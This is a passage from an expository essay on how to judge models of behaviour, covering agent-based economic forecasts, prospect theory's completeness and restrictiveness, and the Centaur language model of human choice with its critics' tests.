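A newer kind of model simulates many households and firms that follow simple rules. Poledna and colleagues built one of Austria in 2023 with 8.8 million simulated agents. According to *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), its short-term forecasts were about as good as those of DSGE models and of vector autoregressions, which forecast several quantities from their own recent values. The gains over much simpler methods can be tiny. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*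 (2024) tested the same model on many countries. Across six horizons, its typical error for inflation ranged from 2% larger to 4% smaller than that of a forecast based only on the latest value. The paper's own model had lower errors than both the earlier model and the latest-value forecast for every quantity it considered in 33 of 38 countries.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) forecasts Austrian growth with a model that uses only about 2,000 simulated workers and a table of what each industry buys from the others. Its year-ahead forecasts for 2011 to 2019 missed by 1.22 percentage points on average, compared with the typical errors of about 1.0 to 1.5 points that Jaraiz gives for international institutions and surveys. In five years without a crisis the model's error was only 0.42 points, close to the best professional forecaster's 0.48, so it averaged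 about 2.2 points in the other four. Forecasters don't know in advance which kind of year is coming. The model also overestimated German growth by 3.7 points and French growth by 2.8.

### Forecasting and intervening

The new models have therefore matched the statistical ones in some periods but have not clearly outperformed them. If forecasting were the only task, economists would have little reason to prefer the new models. The case for them depends on the need to predict what will happen if someone changes the system.

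Europe's central banks now divide the work in roughly this way. *The ESCB forecasting models*, by Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, surveyed 24 of them in 2024, including the European Central Bank (ECB). Most produce their main forecast with semi-structural models, which combine some economic theory with equations fitted to data and leave room for judgement. They tend to use time-series models, which extrapolate from past values, for the short term. Some also use DSGE models, particularly to estimate the effects of a different policy. Euro-area forecasters set inflation in their main models to separately produced figures for roughly the first year. The ECB has also revised its short-term models since the pandemic and the war in Ukraine upset its forecasts.

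In Mankiw's division, practitioners wait for the academics to finish, whereas here the same institution uses both kinds of model at once and chooses between them according to the question. In practice the choice is less clear-cut. In 2003 Mankiw's own council used its older type of model to estimate how many jobs a tax cut would create, which is a question about an intervention. That was defensible if the cut resembled earlier ones closely enough for people to respond as they had before, but it would have been much riskier for a policy with no precedent.

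Models based on individual decisions can also be unreliable for unprecedented policies. Many DSGE models assume that firms change their prices only occasionally, at a fixed average rate. A firm may leave its prices unchanged for a year when inflation is 3%, but not when it is 50%, so a change of policy could alter this fitted rate too.

When the Federal Reserve adopted a new inflation strategy in 2020, Del Negro and colleagues replaced the model's rule for setting interest rates, which they had estimated from past decisions, with one that matched the strategy. If everyone in the model had believed the new rule at once, its effects would have come too early. They therefore assumed that people would come to believe it gradually, at a speed that could not have been estimated from data that predated the change.

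## How should models of human choice be judged?

Economists cannot rerun the 1970s under a different policy, so they rarely get a fair comparison between two models of an economy. Individual choices are easier to study, because researchers can ask hundreds of people the same question and check every theory against the same answers. The standard test asks people to choose between gambles. The leading theory of these choices predicts them much better than the theory before it, but it also has more adjustable parameters.

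### One gamble, two theories

Suppose someone can choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, with nothing otherwise. The gamble gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, but most people take the certain 3.

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in 1944, assumes that people care about how useful a prize is to them (its utility) and weight each utility by its probability. If a gamble pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

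p × u(z₁) + (1 − p) × u(z₂)

Economists often use u(z) = z^α. If α is below 1, each extra point adds less utility than the last, and the person avoids risk. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, 2019) fitted this formula to 8,906 answers that 179 students in Zurich gave to questions on 50 gambles, and got α = 0.98. The gamble above is then worth 0.8 × 4^0.98 = 3.11 and the certain prize 3^0.98 = 2.93, so the theory wrongly predicts that people will gamble.

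In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, people judge prizes as gains or losses from a starting point, and they distort the probabilities:

value = w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

v(z) = z^α for gains, and −(−z)^β for losses

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here z₁ is the prize farther from zero. When γ is below 1, the theory has people respond too little to changes in middling probabilities, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The full theory also counts losses more heavily than equal gains, but this matters only for gambles that include both.

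The Zurich answers give α = 1.024, β = 0.975, γ = 0.525 and δ = 0.5. With these values, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.509. The gamble is worth 0.509 × 4.135 = 2.10 and the certain prize is worth 3.08, so the theory predicts that people will take the 3 points.

Expected utility could also predict this choice if α were below 0.78. It fails when both probabilities are divided by four, which makes the choice one between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. Both expected utilities are then divided by four too, so someone who preferred the certain 3 should still prefer the 3, whatever the shape of u. Kahneman and Tversky tested such a pair of choices in 1979 with prizes of 4,000 and 3,000 Israeli pounds. In the first choice 80% of people took the certain 3,000, but in the second 65% chose the chance of 4,000. Prospect theory predicts this switch with the same four numbers, since the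 values in the second choice are 0.80 for the larger prize and 0.68 for the smaller.

### Are the adjustments epicycles?

A sceptic could say that Tversky and Kahneman designed the theory around choices they already knew about, much as an astronomer might add a circle to make a model fit the observations. The theory doesn't explain why people would distort probabilities along this particular curve, and economists have used several other formulas for it. Many also fit separate numbers for losses, bringing the total to six.

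In the theory's defence, it must use the same curve for every gamble. The curve treats a 5% chance as 9.6%, so the theory predicts that people will pay about 10 points for a 5% chance of winning 100, and about 9 points to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100. The curve therefore connects the appeal of lottery tickets and insurance with the preference for a sure thing.

Probability weighting resembles Ptolemy's equant more than his epicycles. Each epicycle copied a real motion, whereas the equant had no known cause but approximated Kepler's area law. Probability weighting may likewise approximate a real mental process, or it may only summarise people's answers. It is easier to determine how much of the theory's accuracy comes from its flexibility, because economists have found ways to measure that flexibility.

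### How much could anyone have predicted?

People give different answers to the same gamble, so no theory that considers only the prizes and probabilities can predict every answer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore asked how close a theory comes to the best possible forecast. The students had stated the certain amount that they would accept in place of each gamble, called the certainty equivalent. For the best possible forecast, the researchers used a lookup table that gives the average answer to each of the 50 gambles, and they tested every method on answers left out of the fitting. Completeness is the theory's improvement over a simple baseline, as a share of the lookup table's improvement:

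completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − table's error)

The baseline, which predicts that people value a gamble at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81, against 65.58 for the lookup table. Expected utility had an error of 99.67, making it 11% complete, and prospect theory had an error of 67.38, making it 95% complete.

Astronomers did not need such a measure because the planets' positions are almost fully predictable, so any error larger than a few arcminutes in the old tables came from the tables themselves. The limit on how well human behaviour can be predicted has to be estimated, and it varies with the task. The same researchers found that, of the models they tried for how people invent "random" coin flips, the best was only 24% complete.

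The lookup table is 100% complete by definition, but it explains nothing and cannot predict choices for a fifty-first gamble. Completeness also depends on which gambles are tested, and those in Zurich all had exactly two prizes.

### How much could the theory not have fitted?

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, tested whether prospect theory would fit well whatever answers people gave. They took the 25 Zurich gambles that involved gains and generated 100 sets of answers to them. The answers were random, except that each lay between the gamble's two prizes and a plainly better gamble never got a lower answer. They fitted the theory to each set and divided its error by the baseline's. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that can match any answers, as unlimited epicycles can match any repeating path, and 1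 for a theory that never beats the baseline.

Prospect theory removed 71% of the baseline's error even when the answers were invented, so removing 95% on real answers is less impressive than it looks. Its score of 0.29 is the share of error left on the invented answers. That score is rough, since it ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 with slight changes to how the invented answers were drawn.

| Version | Fitted numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
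|---|---|---|---|
| Curved value of money and full probability weighting | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Curved value of money and weighting without δ | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Full probability weighting only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curved value of money only (expected utility) | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |

Expected utility scores slightly higher here than its earlier 11% because these figures leave out losses. Removing the curved value of money lowers the full theory's completeness by 4 points and makes the theory much more restrictive, while removing the probability weighting lowers completeness by 77 points. If any part of prospect theory should be called an epicycle, it is the curved value of money, which the theory inherited from expected utility.

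Both measures set a theory's parameters to the values that best fit the data. Astronomers usually had to forecast with the values already in their tables, and Einsiedler's *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) applies a similar test to theories of choice. Einsiedler draws each theory's parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies support, then checks its predictions for the Zurich gambles. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility keeps 85%, but its fitted completeness is much lower. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, keeps only 3%. The formulas alone rule out little behaviour, but adding the usual parameter values rules out most of what they allow.

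### Taking a model to new people and new gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared the two theories with machine learning on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. One machine-learning method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort gambles by a series of yes-or-no questions. When tested on the group it had learned from, the forest beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's typical error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

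The researchers then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided each prediction error by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the second group. Excluding the highest and lowest 5%, these ratios ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst failures were much larger than prospect theory's.

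Flexibility was only part of the reason. In one study, people in 30 countries answered almost exactly the same gambles, and on those groups the errors of the theories and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. The forest had trouble when the gambles changed. Suppose people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3, and a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 10 at 11. A decision tree trained only on the first gamble predicts 3 for the second. Expected utility, with α set to match the first answer, predicts a little under 11.

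In three of the 44 groups, every gamble had the same pair of prizes. When the forest was trained on one of these groups, its error on the others averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the remaining groups. The gap also narrowed when the methods were trained on three groups instead of one, so data that covers more kinds of gamble can partly make up for the lack of a theory.

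### Centaur

Prospect theory describes choices between gambles and does not cover how people learn, remember or plan. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover all of these with a single model called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw and did. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one sample transcript, a participant is offered the choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points, and takes the 3.

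They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the participants' responses. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. The table converts the models' average scores into typical probabilities, so higher is better. The specialised models are existing psychological models designed for one kind of task.

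| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Known task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, never seen in training | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, never seen in training | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Part of this lead comes from how the models were tested. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to some of a person's choices and predict the rest, but here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

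Centaur predicts less well when it has to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. In four tests, the model's error was 17% to 50% lower than Centaur's.

### What the critics tested

Centaur's main scores measure how well it predicts a person's next choice given all of their earlier ones. An astronomer who started each night's forecast from the previous night's sighting would look accurate with almost any theory. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore also had Centaur make choices based on its own earlier ones instead of a person's.

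In one task, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch within several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted single choices worse, but its switching was closer to how a learner should behave. The choices to be predicted came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, so the test is better evidence of Centaur's own behaviour than of its accuracy. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, a specialised model was better at both predicting people and behaving like them.

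A third task gave players either one free choice or six. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the way people's choices changed with the number of rounds left. The findings are compatible because they concern different features of play.

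Other critics suspected that Centaur was not using the task descriptions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, a 2025 commentary, reports that Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* tested Centaur with crucial information removed from the instructions, and that it still predicted people much better than the specialised models did. The commentary tested more drastic changes on four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were deleted or replaced by an order always to answer J, and on two when everything except the past choices was deleted. People's answers contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that a model can exploit without knowing what the task is. But Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than in the original,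 so it was making some use of the text.

Binz and colleagues found that the model Centaur predicts how well people remember lists of digits. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) tested whether it also has human limits. When he gave it longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas people usually manage about seven. It also responded accurately when asked to do so in a thousandth of a second. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon failed in a similar way, giving good longitudes but impossible distances.

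### What Centaur explains

Bowers's other objection would stand even if Centaur passed all these tests. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that the purpose of cognitive science is to explain. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently inside (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*).

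*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach would fit almost any data with some regularity, human or not. Hanson made the same point about epicycles. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur reproduced an artificial agent's responses with only 35% accuracy, against 64% for people's. That result is evidence about the trained model, but the objection is to the method, which could be applied to the agent's responses instead.

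The team does not seem to have published a formal reply to its critics, but the original paper contains a partial answer. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that they were picking the product with more positive ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then combined the two strategies in a weighted average, which anyone can read and which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 on Akaike's criterion, against 72.5).

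Centaur was used here to identify which errors could be avoided. This is a real use for an accurate but opaque model, whether or not it thinks as people do. The evidence is one experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of the mind as the next step, so they do not claim to have one yet.

### Prediction against explanation

Statisticians and psychologists were arguing about this before Centaur. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli pointed out that the true model of a process can forecast worse than a simpler, false one. Suppose an outcome depends slightly on some factor. Leaving the factor out makes every forecast a little wrong, but including it also adds error, because its effect has to be estimated from limited data. Forecasts are better without the factor if its true effect is smaller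 than the typical error in estimating it. If the effect is 0.1 and the scatter of the data is 1, the typical error is 0.14 with 50 observations and 0.07 with 200 (assuming the factor is unrelated to the others). The false model therefore forecasts better with 50 observations and the true one with 200.

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that psychologists had concentrated so heavily on explaining behaviour that they had produced elaborate theories with little ability to predict it. Researchers often judged a theory by how well it fitted the data that had suggested it, which invites overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended larger samples and routine tests on new data, and expected better prediction to lead eventually to better explanation.

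Bowers and Yarkoni disagree less than they seem to. A theory that cannot predict new data has explained little, but prediction is not enough, since the Zurich lookup table predicts as well as possible and explains nothing. In 2021, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed classifying studies by whether they aim to predict outcomes or to estimate particular effects, and by whether they deal with situations like those already observed or with changed ones. They wanted more work that predicts outcomes in changed situations, which is the hardest combination. Andrews and colleagues present their transfer test as a step in that direction.

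### Four questions from the planets

Anyone judging a model of behaviour should first ask which quantity it predicts, because a model can be right about one quantity and wrong about another, as Kepler's rejected model of Mars was. The version of prospect theory fitted in Zurich predicts a group's average answer, not any one student's. Centaur does best at predicting the next choice, and that success does not carry over to whole sequences of choices or to the limits of memory.

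The range of cases a model is tested on matters as much. Prospect theory's 95% comes from two-prize gambles given to students in one city. Psych-101 is much broader, but Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards people from Western, educated and rich societies.

The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility, since prospect theory has three and can match most invented answers fairly well. A better check is how well the model fits data that could have occurred but did not.

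The last question is whether the model must still predict well after an intervention, since Lucas's warning about fitted equations applies to gambles as well as to inflation. Andrews and colleagues give the example of predicting the revenue from a new tax rate using data collected under the old one. Their method can estimate the likely error only if there are data from before and after many earlier changes. Without such data, the forecast depends on whether the model correctly represents why people choose as they do. In the test of Centaur, the instruction to always answer J was a small intervention of this kind. People would have obeyed it, but Centaur largely went on predicting the choices they had made under the original instructions.
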